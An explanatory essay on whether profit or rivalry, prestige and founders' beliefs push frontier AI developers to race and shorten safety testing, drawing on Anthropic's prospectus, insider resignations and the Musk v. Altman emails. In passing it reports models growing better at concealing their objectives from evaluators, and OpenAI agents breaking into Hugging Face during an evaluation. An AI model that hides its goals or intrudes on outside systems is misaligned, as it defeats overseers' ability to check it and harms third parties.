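# Profit motive as a driver of racing and corner-cutting in frontier AI

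## The dispute over why AI companies race

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Critics accuse the few organisations that build these models, mostly American and Chinese, of rushing at the expense of safety. For example, evaluators at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had six months to test GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days to test o3 two years later, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which relays a Financial Times investigation. Insiders attribute the hurry to a wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

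A company might want to keep pace with its rivals to make money, but a university department or a navy might also want to keep pace with its rivals. The desire to keep up therefore doesn't establish how much of the haste comes from the pursuit of profit and how much from rivalry, prestige, ideology and founders' beliefs, any of which could drive a race under any kind of ownership. The distinction matters for policy because changing a company's owners or limiting its returns should slow the race if profit is the main cause, but if rivalry is, a nationalised laboratory with a foreign competitor might go just as fast.

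### Racing and cutting corners

A frontier developer, or lab, is any organisation that trains frontier models, whether a company, a non-profit or a public body. Before a release, its evaluators carry out safety testing, which means checking the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computer systems, and for unintended behaviour. The testing window is the time they have with the model before its release.

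A developer races when it speeds up development or release because a rival might get there first. It cuts corners when it skips, shortens or weakens safety work that it would otherwise have done. Corner-cutting is hard to prove because nobody can observe the tests a developer would have run under less pressure. A one-week testing window may be a sign of neglect, or automated tests may now do in days what people once did in months. Racing and corner-cutting can also happen separately. A developer can race by buying more chips without changing its tests, and one with no apparent rival may still skip tests out of optimism or to save money.

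### What "the profit motive" runs together

People who blame the profit motive for haste may mean any of five things, and a developer can have some of them without the others.

Strictly, the profit motive is the owners' aim of making money from the organisation, and its strength is hard to judge from the outside. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, owned 67.4% of it in November 2026. That stake made up most of his US$55 billion fortune, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026). The seven co-founders of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Even an owner that is a charity can have a large financial stake in the business. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls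 OpenAI, held equity and share rights worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

A company needs revenue whether its owners are generous or greedy. By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months, according to its share prospectus as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A year of sales at the third-quarter pace would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due, before any other costs. The company also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it was in no danger of closing. Still, a developer with such commitments has to care when its next product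 ships, whatever its founders do with their shares.

A developer with nothing to sell can still need capital. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2024 to build a system that surpasses humans across most intellectual tasks. It had no product, no revenue and a $32 billion valuation when the chipmaker Nvidia bought a stake in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Its backers are paying for the prospect of a breakthrough. A developer in that position feels no pressure to ship by the end of the quarter, but it may well feel pressure to show progress before the next funding round. Commercial pressure is the need to win customers, revenue or investment to keep operating, so it covers both sales and fundraising. Revenue pressure is the narrower part that comes from having to sell products soon.

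Fear of losing to a rival can drive developers even when no money is at stake. Its strength depends on competitive pressure, meaning how much a little more effort or haste raises the chance of beating a rival, whatever the prize. A developer has a strong reason to hurry if releasing a month earlier lifts its chance of being first from 50% to 60%. It has hardly any reason if it is so far behind that the month lifts its chance from 1% to 1.1%, and none if its lead is unassailable. The value of the prize is a separate quantity, and multiplying it by the gain in probability gives the value of the month. Profit makes the prize bigger, but so does military advantage. American officials, for instance, fear the geopolitical power that China would gain from having the stronger AI.

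A final motive is the wish to be first for its own sake. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an internal model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI had tried this after seeing rumours that an Anthropic model had already done so, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. The prize for solving one is $1 million, a negligible sum for a company valued at $852 billion.

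### Who owns the developers

The seven main developers differ in which of these pressures they face. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 reorganisation, according to Mint's *OpenAI warns Microsoft could be a ‘risk factor’ in its business*, and the Foundation held roughly 26% in May 2026, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). DeepSeek grew out of Liang's hedge fund and has recently taken on outside shareholders. The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest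 AI model creator* lists the state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom among them.

| Developer | Owner | Who controls it | Where its money comes from | Must it earn revenue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation, Microsoft, other investors | The Foundation, a non-profit | Sales of about $50 billion a year; investors including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank | Yes; it expected no positive cash flow before 2029 |
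| Anthropic | Public shareholders since November 2026; founders; Amazon and Google | Founders hold 50.1% of votes; a trust elects most directors | Sales of $17 billion in the third quarter; $81.3 billion from its listing | Yes, to meet its computing commitments |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin held about half the votes in 2025 | Alphabet's advertising and cloud business | Not by itself; the parent can carry it |
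| Meta | Public shareholders and Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, who held most votes in 2025 | Advertising | Not from AI; advertising can carry it |
| xAI | SpaceX, listed in June 2026 | Elon Musk | SpaceX's share sale and other businesses | Partly; the parent was itself losing money in mid-2026 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng (67.4%) and outside investors | Liang | Liang's hedge fund at first; now investors as well | Little so far; it may list in 2027 |
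| Safe Superintelligence | Private investors, including Nvidia | Sutskever is chief executive | Investors | No, for now |

On paper, a non-profit controls the developer accused of shortening its tests. That could mean non-profit control does little, or that the need for revenue overrides it. Rivals also own stakes in one another. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, so Alphabet's shareholders gain something even when Claude beats Google's own models. If money were the only motive, that stake would weaken the rivalry between the two companies, though not between their researchers.

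### Four explanations and what each implies

The first view is that the pursuit of profit makes companies rush, because investors expect returns that only the leading developers can deliver, and that companies therefore sacrifice safety whenever it would slow them down. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) presents the critics' argument that labs will have to outpace competitors to profit from the more than $7 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects to be spent on AI over five years. If this view is right, companies would shorten testing as a share listing or revenue target approached. Developers without revenue pressure would test for longer and be more willing to delay releases, and any given developer would have been more patient before it had customers.

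This view could mean that the damage comes from owners' greed or from the need for revenue. If greed is the cause, limiting owners' returns should help. OpenAI adopted such a limit in 2019, when it capped investors' gains at 100 times their stake. If the need for revenue is the cause, a cap changes little, because a capped company still has to pay for its computers.

Others think that prestige and belief drive the race, and that money is mostly the means. On this view, founders want to be the people who build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most tasks, or they think it would be safer in their own hands than in anyone else's. Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that Liang kept telling prospective investors in 2026 that AGI was his goal. If so, companies' haste should depend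 more on rivals' announcements than on their own finances, and a developer with nothing to sell should hurry too. One such developer, Safe Superintelligence, says on its website that it will advance capabilities "as fast as possible", though it adds that safety must always stay ahead.

The third view is that markets reward safety, because customers will not pay for systems they cannot trust. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Courts may add to the pressure. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, though only after resisting shareholder activists on the issue for years. If market discipline works, customers should leave a developer after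 a serious incident, and developers with demanding business clients should test at least as thoroughly as those with none. Developers should also take less care to prevent externalities, which are harms to people outside the deal, because buyers pay much less for protection against these than against harms to themselves. A developer could therefore guard carefully against leaks of clients' data while being lax about the risk of a pandemic.

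The last view, held by socialists, is that AI can be made safe only under the control of a body that does not seek profit, such as a state, a trust, or an assembly of workers or citizens. It shares the first view's diagnosis and adds that no reform inside the market will last. If so, benefit corporations, trusts and caps should give way when they become expensive, and a developer free of both profit-seeking owners and the need for commercial funding should be more willing to stop. There is almost no evidence to test the second prediction, since every developer in the table relies on private investors or a commercial parent. OpenAI is an awkward case for this view because a non-profit controls it. A defender can fairly reply that a non-profit that owns a business, and needs Microsoft's and Amazon's money to run it, has not escaped the market. If so, the legal identity of the controlling body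 matters little, and the source of the money may matter more.

### Why conduct is a poor guide to motive

Several causes drive the race at once. The Millennium Prize episode looks like pure vanity, yet people inside OpenAI saw it as a victory in a commercial race, and a spectacular result also helps a company that hopes to sell shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to separate these motives when the company filed for a listing in June 2026. He told CNBC that there was a race to deliver the best technology and build the best business, but that going public was only "a financing event", according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. He still described the technology and the business as part of one race. Refusing money doesn't settle a founder's motive either. Meta tried to buy SSI outright and failed, according to i-SCOOP, which is equally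 consistent with a founder who cares only about the mission and one who expects the company to be worth far more later. SSI says it is insulated from "short-term commercial pressures" but doesn't mention long-term ones.

Most of the people who give evidence about the companies' motives have a side in the dispute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei's promise, made the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. He may mean it, but it is also what a safety-minded brand would want its new shareholders and customers to hear. Calls for a slowdown meet similar suspicion. Some sceptics told Hindustan Times that OpenAI and Anthropic, with computing costs mounting, had financial reasons to delay their listings, whatever they said about safety. Former employees such as Daniel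 Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, know the companies from inside, but he now campaigns on the issue. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relays a Financial Times account of shortened tests that relies on eight unnamed people. Mills reports that even independent evaluators face doubts, because some have close ties to the industry and share its funders.

Statements in a prospectus deserve more weight than other testimony because a company can be sued if they are misleading. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its founders' control could lead to decisions against investors' financial interests. But companies also fill such documents with stock warnings. When OpenAI told investors that its dependence on Microsoft was a risk, a spokesperson called the passage a standard legal disclosure. Actions that involve a sacrifice, such as delaying a launch or resigning,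 are better evidence than a prospectus or other testimony, provided the delay really was a sacrifice.

The sample is also very small. The seven developers differ in country, age, size, wealth and founder as well as in ownership, so any contrast between two of them has half a dozen possible explanations. SSI, the clearest case of a developer without revenue pressure, had released nothing when Nvidia invested, so there is no testing window to measure. Newer research companies would enlarge the sample only a little. The Economist counted 29 founded in two years, with $23 billion between them. It found that fewer than 35% had released anything commercial and only slightly more than half had published code, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

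Selection also distorts the sample. Training frontier models costs so much that developers unwilling to raise billions, or content to let others go first, drop out of the group under study. The remaining developers will all look eager to raise capital and quick to release, whether because of their owners' motives or because they had to be to stay in. Comparing one developer with itself before and after its finances changed avoids some of this problem. OpenAI and DeepMind both allow such a comparison, although their rivals, their models and many of their staff changed in the same years.

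## The case that the pursuit of profit drives haste

The strongest argument that profit causes haste rests on a company's need for money, and it could hold even if the founders planned to give away all their shares. Training a frontier model costs more than a young company earns, so the company has to raise capital from investors, who expect large revenue later. Customers mostly want the newest model, so revenue depends on having one. A month's delay for safety work therefore costs the company money immediately, while the harm that the work might prevent would fall mostly on outsiders.

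Of the seven main developers, only Anthropic both depends on selling AI models for its income and has published full accounts, so its finances are the best check on each step of the argument. It filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, shortly before its listing.

### Capital and expected revenue

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, more than half its revenue. Less than a third of that spending went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Developers have to book much of their capacity years ahead, before they know how much customers will use, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).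 A company that books too much has to pay for idle machines, while one that books too little may be unable to train competitive models, a danger Anthropic described to investors, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Tallies of what Anthropic has promised to pay vary with what one counts. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) gives a total of up to $807 billion, based on the October prospectus. Some of that is optional. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX could cost up to $120.5 billion, but Anthropic can leave it from 2027 at 90 days' notice, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The amount Anthropic owes regardless of its sales matters most for the argument, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization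 risks* puts it at $417 billion or more, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026.

Anthropic's sales are growing fast but are still below what its compute deals are expected to cost. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. Sales at the third-quarter pace would cover only about two-thirds of that. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company as saying "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash for these commitments.

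Investors watch Anthropic's revenue growth closely. Revenue rose by 145% in the second quarter and 45% in the third. The Business Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that in October, investors' valuations of the company fell from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion within a week, after it had shown them some of its finances. At the lower valuation, a company has to sell a third more of its shares to raise the same sum, so a slow quarter makes capital more expensive. However, share prices were falling around the world in the same weeks, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) infers from prediction markets that the third-quarter figure lowered Anthropic's valuation by only about 4%.

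Anthropic left a blank in its October filing for that month's revenue run rate, and investors were waiting for the number, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). The former analyst Henry Blodget had calculated that monthly growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September. Slowing growth and investors' attention to a single month's revenue give management an obvious reason to want a strong product on the market before the shares go on sale.

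OpenAI's finances are harder to see. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, close to half of which were payments to Microsoft. The figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified, but OpenAI has never filed them with the regulator. Its sales have since grown to about $50 billion a year, but that figure is unaudited, as are its spending plans. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI's computing commitments came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years. That averages $175 billion a year, about 13 times its 2025 revenue. If that was even roughly right, OpenAI was relying on future growth still more heavily than Anthropic.

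### What a late model costs

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on continuing to build "the most advanced and capable AI models", The Business Times reports. Its customers could leave quickly, because 83% of revenue in the first half of the year came from usage-based charges and many contracts let customers cut back or stop with little or no notice. Five customers brought in about a quarter of sales.

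Cheaper competitors add to the pressure. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. By that estimate, a developer whose newest model was four months behind the leaders would be charging for what others give away. Prices are falling too. Anthropic cut the price of its Claude Opus models by 20% in September, two months after OpenAI made a much larger cut. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slow third quarter partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though summer may also have played a part.

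The 80% figure overstates what a delay would cost, however. Many customers move to the newest Claude when it appears, and if it had appeared a month later, they might have kept paying for the old one. By September, those who had been customers a year earlier were, as a group, spending about nine times as much with Anthropic. Anthropic also said that demand had consistently exceeded its computing capacity, and a company that sells everything it can produce loses less from a late product than one with idle machines. Newer models still help when capacity is short, because they can do more work on the same chips.

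Growth of 45% a quarter is about 13% a month. By a rough calculation, if a one-month delay stopped growth entirely for that month, revenue in the next quarter would be about $2.8 billion lower than without the delay. At September's growth of 4% a month, the loss would be nearer $0.7 billion. Both figures are probably too high, since revenue also grows for reasons unrelated to new models, although they leave out customers who switch to a rival and never return. Anthropic's cash reserves would easily cover either loss, but a reputation among investors for falling behind would do it more harm.

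### Who bears the harm

The last step in the argument is that a company's owners don't bear all the harm it causes. Suppose, using invented odds, that a month of extra testing costs a company $2.8 billion in sales and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The testing is worth $10 billion to the world, so the company ought to do it. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, the testing is worth at most $1.5 billion to them, and owners who cared only about money would skip it. They would do it if it cost only $0.7 billion. Owners therefore have the strongest reason to cut corners when sales are growing fastest, which is also when the models are likely to be spreading fastest.

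Insurance normally discourages carelessness by charging careless companies more, but Anthropic told investors that a catastrophe caused by AI might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any developer could bring public anger and sweeping regulation on all of them. That gives each developer some reason to be careful, but a weak one, because its rivals share the benefit of its care.

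Anthropic also acknowledged that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less careful competitors. It warned that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", now that Claude contributes to the company's research. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic disclosed in an amended version of the prospectus that it had already used AI to develop models whose jumps in ability its specialists did not recognise until development was over, though it did not class any model as having set off a dramatic acceleration. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company expects its ability to measure whether models behave as intended may decline, because models have become better at concealing their objectives.

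David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety. That is a fair description, but the warnings don't show that profit determines the pace of development. Anthropic attributed the danger to AI speeding up its own development, which could also happen in a government laboratory. Mowshowitz's reading of the business plan is stronger evidence for the profit argument. He takes the plan's core to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to rivals without it. If he is right, the step that most alarms the company's own safety staff is also one it thinks it needs commercially.

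### Shares as pay

Employees as well as investors gain from a high valuation. AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which usually arrive in instalments over several years, so anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. An employee with $10 million of Anthropic's shares would have lost $2.5 million on paper when the valuation fell from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. That employee has a personal reason to dislike a delay, even without pressure from investors. Managers also have a reason to keep the price rising, because rivals can more easily hire people whose shares have stopped gaining value.

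Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of shares that will also give employees other than the co-founders votes on certain limited matters, but no money. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust that elects most of the directors. People whose savings depend on Anthropic's valuation would then help decide whether to overrule a body with no financial stake.

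It is uncertain how much owning equity sways employees. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote in September that he would gladly burn his equity for a 1% better chance of humanity surviving, Hindustan Times reported. Employees may also be more cautious than outside investors, who can spread their money over many companies. An employee's wealth often sits in one company, so an accident that sank it would cost the employee far more.

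OpenAI's treatment of departing staff is firmer evidence that equity affects behaviour. Until 2024, those who refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. The link to haste is indirect. OpenAI was using equity to keep former staff silent, and outsiders learn about skipped tests largely from people who have left.

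### What insiders claim

Some of the best evidence that profit drives haste comes from people who have worked at these companies, although several of them claim less than their admirers suggest. The most direct account is from Jan Leike, who helped to lead OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. His complaint was about how a company with something to sell divides its resources. But Leike then went to Anthropic, which also sells products, so he evidently didn't think that commerce always has this effect.

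A month later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that special company structures would not be enough to change this. They asked for protection for staff who raise concerns. They objected to secrecy and did not claim that money makes companies release models too early, although a company can hurry more easily when outsiders cannot inspect it.

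Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, does make that claim. In September 2026 he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "moving fast and breaking things" in their quest for market share. He has also told Mills that he does not believe AI can be scaled safely at all, and that the leading companies should stop using their vast computing power to improve models. This second complaint is different, because if scaling is unsafe whoever does it, a charity or a ministry with the same computers would be dangerous too. Removing the profit motive would then help only by reducing the desire to scale.

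Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the same month because, according to Hindustan Times, he feared that the company and its competitors were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity. His reported reason did not include money, so his resignation is weaker evidence for the profit argument than people sometimes assume.

None of these witnesses separates commercial motives from rivalry, and doing so from inside a company would be difficult. An employee can see a deadline moved up when a competitor announces something, but even the managers who moved it may not know whether they were thinking of revenue or of being beaten.

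### Developers as ordinary profit-maximisers

Some writers on AI policy argue that outsiders should analyse large AI developers as they would oil or drug companies, as businesses that maximise profit whatever their managers want, because no other kind can stay at the frontier. They say that only big technology companies and large investors can pay for the computing, and that these funders will not keep paying for a model that its maker might refuse to release. A laboratory that resisted commercial pressure would lose its chips and then its staff to one that did not. Their main example is OpenAI, whose board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to him and to the employees who threatened to follow, and he was back within days.

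People who make this case conclude that outsiders should expect voluntary safety policies to last only until they become expensive, and should treat a developer's advice on regulation as lobbying. They accept that companies will pay for safety research that makes products more reliable, because customers want reliability. They expect profit and safety to conflict when the reward for being first is large enough to justify a riskier release, and when governments propose rules that would bind the company.

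The argument explains a good deal without assuming that anyone is a hypocrite. Ten days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and the prospectus shows why stopping alone would have been expensive. But taken literally, the claim is too strong. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company had refused to permit all lawful uses, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. An ordinary profit-maximiser would probably have taken the business. The refusal may have pleased other customers and helped with recruitment, but if every sacrifice counts as an investment in reputation, no conduct could count against the theory. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that developers can make sacrifices their investors will tolerate, and that investors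 will tolerate fewer of them as the sums grow.

### Years of losses

A sceptic will object that people seeking wealth would be unlikely to choose this business. Anthropic had revenue of $386 million in 2024 and an operating loss of $2.98 billion. In 2025 its revenue grew twelvefold, but its operating loss also grew, to $8.06 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). The company has made a net loss every year since its founding in 2021. Its founders were already leading researchers who could have earned a fortune at Google with far less risk, and they have since pledged most of their equity to charity.

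But a company that is buying a place in a future market also loses money for years. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Its accounts for that half-year still show a net loss of $80.7 billion, largely because the company had become more valuable. Amazon, Google and others had lent it money through notes that convert into shares. As Anthropic's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules made the company record most of that increase as a loss. On paper, its backers gained roughly as much as it appeared to lose.

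Losses can make commercial pressure worse. In 2024 Anthropic was spending far more than it earned and could continue only while investors believed in its next model. A profitable company can ignore a doubtful investor, at least for a while. Current profit is therefore a poor measure of commercial pressure, and the pressure to pursue future profit may have been strongest in the years when companies were losing money.

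The objection about founders is harder to answer. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026, and a stake in it is worth more than any salary, but nobody could have counted on that in 2021. Expected profit explains why investors put money in and why many employees joined, but it explains less well why seven people left good jobs to start the company or why they would give most of the proceeds away.

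The first link in the chain has the same difficulty. By mid-2026 Anthropic no longer needed investors to survive. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the half-year, and among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash. It now needs rapid growth because it chose to sign contracts that only rapid growth can pay for. A company would have signed them if it expected an enormous market and wanted a large share of it, but also if it expected AI to transform the world within a few years and wanted careful people to be in the lead when that happened.

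## The case that prestige, ideology and founders' beliefs drive the race

The belief that careful people should lead AI development predates any frontier developer's revenue. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the case made public hundreds of pages of the founders' emails, messages and private notes. The founders wrote most of them when they had no customers and little reason to expect that a court would read them. Both sides chose which passages to publicise, but the documents are better evidence of motive than the founders' later statements.

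People who think money is secondary point to the founders' conviction that AI was coming regardless of what they did, the wish for scientific credit, and ideas about what should succeed humanity. The evidence is much stronger for the conviction than for the ideas about succession.

### Better us than them

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If humanity was going to develop it anyway, he added, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, run through a non-profit. The email opens *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence.

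Musk particularly feared DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014, and its head, Demis Hassabis. According to Field (2026), in *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Musk wanted to call the new organisation Freemind to contrast it with what he saw as DeepMind's plan for a single all-powerful system. By February 2016 he was telling colleagues that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress".

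This motive doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to want money, but profit still plays a part. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes trial evidence that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than profit-driven companies such as Google and Facebook. They were starting a charity to compete with these companies partly because the companies were run for profit.

Others later used the same reasoning against OpenAI. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and the company describes its position as a bet that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier rather than leave it to those who care less. It adds that researchers need the most capable models to study their dangers. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023 to compete with it. At most one of these organisations can be the most careful, so most of the people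 who have acted on this reasoning must be wrong to think theirs is.

The argument for entering the race can fail even if the founder is right about being more careful than existing developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it reaches AGI first, and a careful one has a 10% chance. If only the careless developer is competing, the risk is 20%. If a careful one enters and has a 40% chance of getting there first, the risk falls to 16%. But if competition makes both of them hurry, and this raises their risks by a quarter, to 25% and 12.5%, the total goes back up to 20%. The case for entering therefore depends on how much the newcomer hurries everyone else, which its founders are badly placed to judge.

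On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make large counteroffers to everyone who had signed up. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding team member's salary by $100,000. Fear on one side and presumably pride on the other, both non-commercial motives, had started a bidding war before OpenAI had done any research.

Fear of foreign governments was also one of the early reasons for OpenAI to become a business. In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and suggested it might be a reason to change course. Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president, agreed. According to OpenAI's own account (2024), he sketched a path from non-profit to for-profit company in 2018 and eventually to a government project.

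Dario Amodei still makes the argument about China. In a November 2026 essay, he called pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He estimated that American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

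On those figures, the six-week delay he announced in the same essay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of the American lead. His argument is therefore a reason not to stop for a year, but it doesn't explain well why a company would rush to save a few days. It also gives Anthropic no reason to release a model before OpenAI does, unless one adds the older claim that OpenAI is the wrong company to be in front.

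### Being first

Scientists who publish a discovery first get most of the credit. OpenAI's attempt on a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, prompted by the rumour about Anthropic, followed that pattern. Hindustan Times reported that when researchers believed their model had succeeded, they called one another excitedly and posted about it on Slack. A law firm choosing a model to review contracts has little reason to care which company proved a theorem first, but an investor might, and both companies were then planning to sell shares, possibly by the end of the year.

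Prestige is easier to separate from money in the years when OpenAI was a charity with nothing to sell. In February 2016 Musk told his colleagues they had to achieve something significant in the next six to nine months to show that OpenAI was serious. Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, replied that a conventionally significant result was possible in that time but that a field-altering one would be harder and take longer. In July 2017 Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to build safe AGI, starting with having the best results in AI each year.

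In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's company Tesla, sent Musk a chart of how many papers each institution had submitted to a leading conference. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities between 20 and 30 each. Within the hour Musk forwarded it to OpenAI's leaders and told them they were on a path of "certain failure relative to Google". The measure that alarmed him was an academic one, and no revenue was at stake. Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers, and compared its public demonstrations with DeepMind's instead.

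Even then, prestige was useful for recruiting. OpenAI paid much less than its rivals, and Musk wanted an early success so that talented people would notice the new laboratory. In one journal entry, Brockman also treated raising money as a personal contest for prestige. After a meeting in November 2017 at which Musk doubted that a non-profit could raise billions, Brockman wrote that success would show Musk they could "outperform him even at something he's great at".

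It is less clear that a race for credit makes a developer careless. The model OpenAI used on the mathematics problem was internal, so customers weren't exposed to it, and rushing to announce a proof needn't shorten testing before a product launch. But a developer that rushes an experiment to beat a rival can do harm without releasing anything. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 were being evaluated at the time.

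### Machines as successors

Some influential people in AI would not see the replacement of humanity as a disaster. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by trial and error who used to work at DeepMind, said in 2023 that AI could displace people from existence and that "we should not resist succession". Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly called superintelligent AI the next step in evolution and dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from it as "sentimental nonsense".

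In April 2026 Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because Page had once called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI, according to Fortune (2026). The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard the two men argue at a party, gave a similar account in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Musk and Tegmark both disagree with Page and campaign about the dangers of AI, so they may have oversimplified his position.

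People who welcome succession by AI have less reason to slow down, because the outcome safety researchers are trying to prevent seems less bad to them. But a view about the far future doesn't determine when a company releases a product, and there is no public sign that Page or Sutton hurried one because of it. By Musk's account, the view mattered mainly because it frightened him into funding a competitor.

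In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres argue more broadly that a group of overlapping ideological movements explains why wealthy people decided to fund AGI at all. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements have variously looked forward to a future transformed by technology or tried to work out how to do the most good in it. Gebru and Torres trace them to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They object that AGI has no defined purpose, so engineers cannot test it for safety as they would a bridge or a drug, and they want developers to build systems for specific tasks instead.

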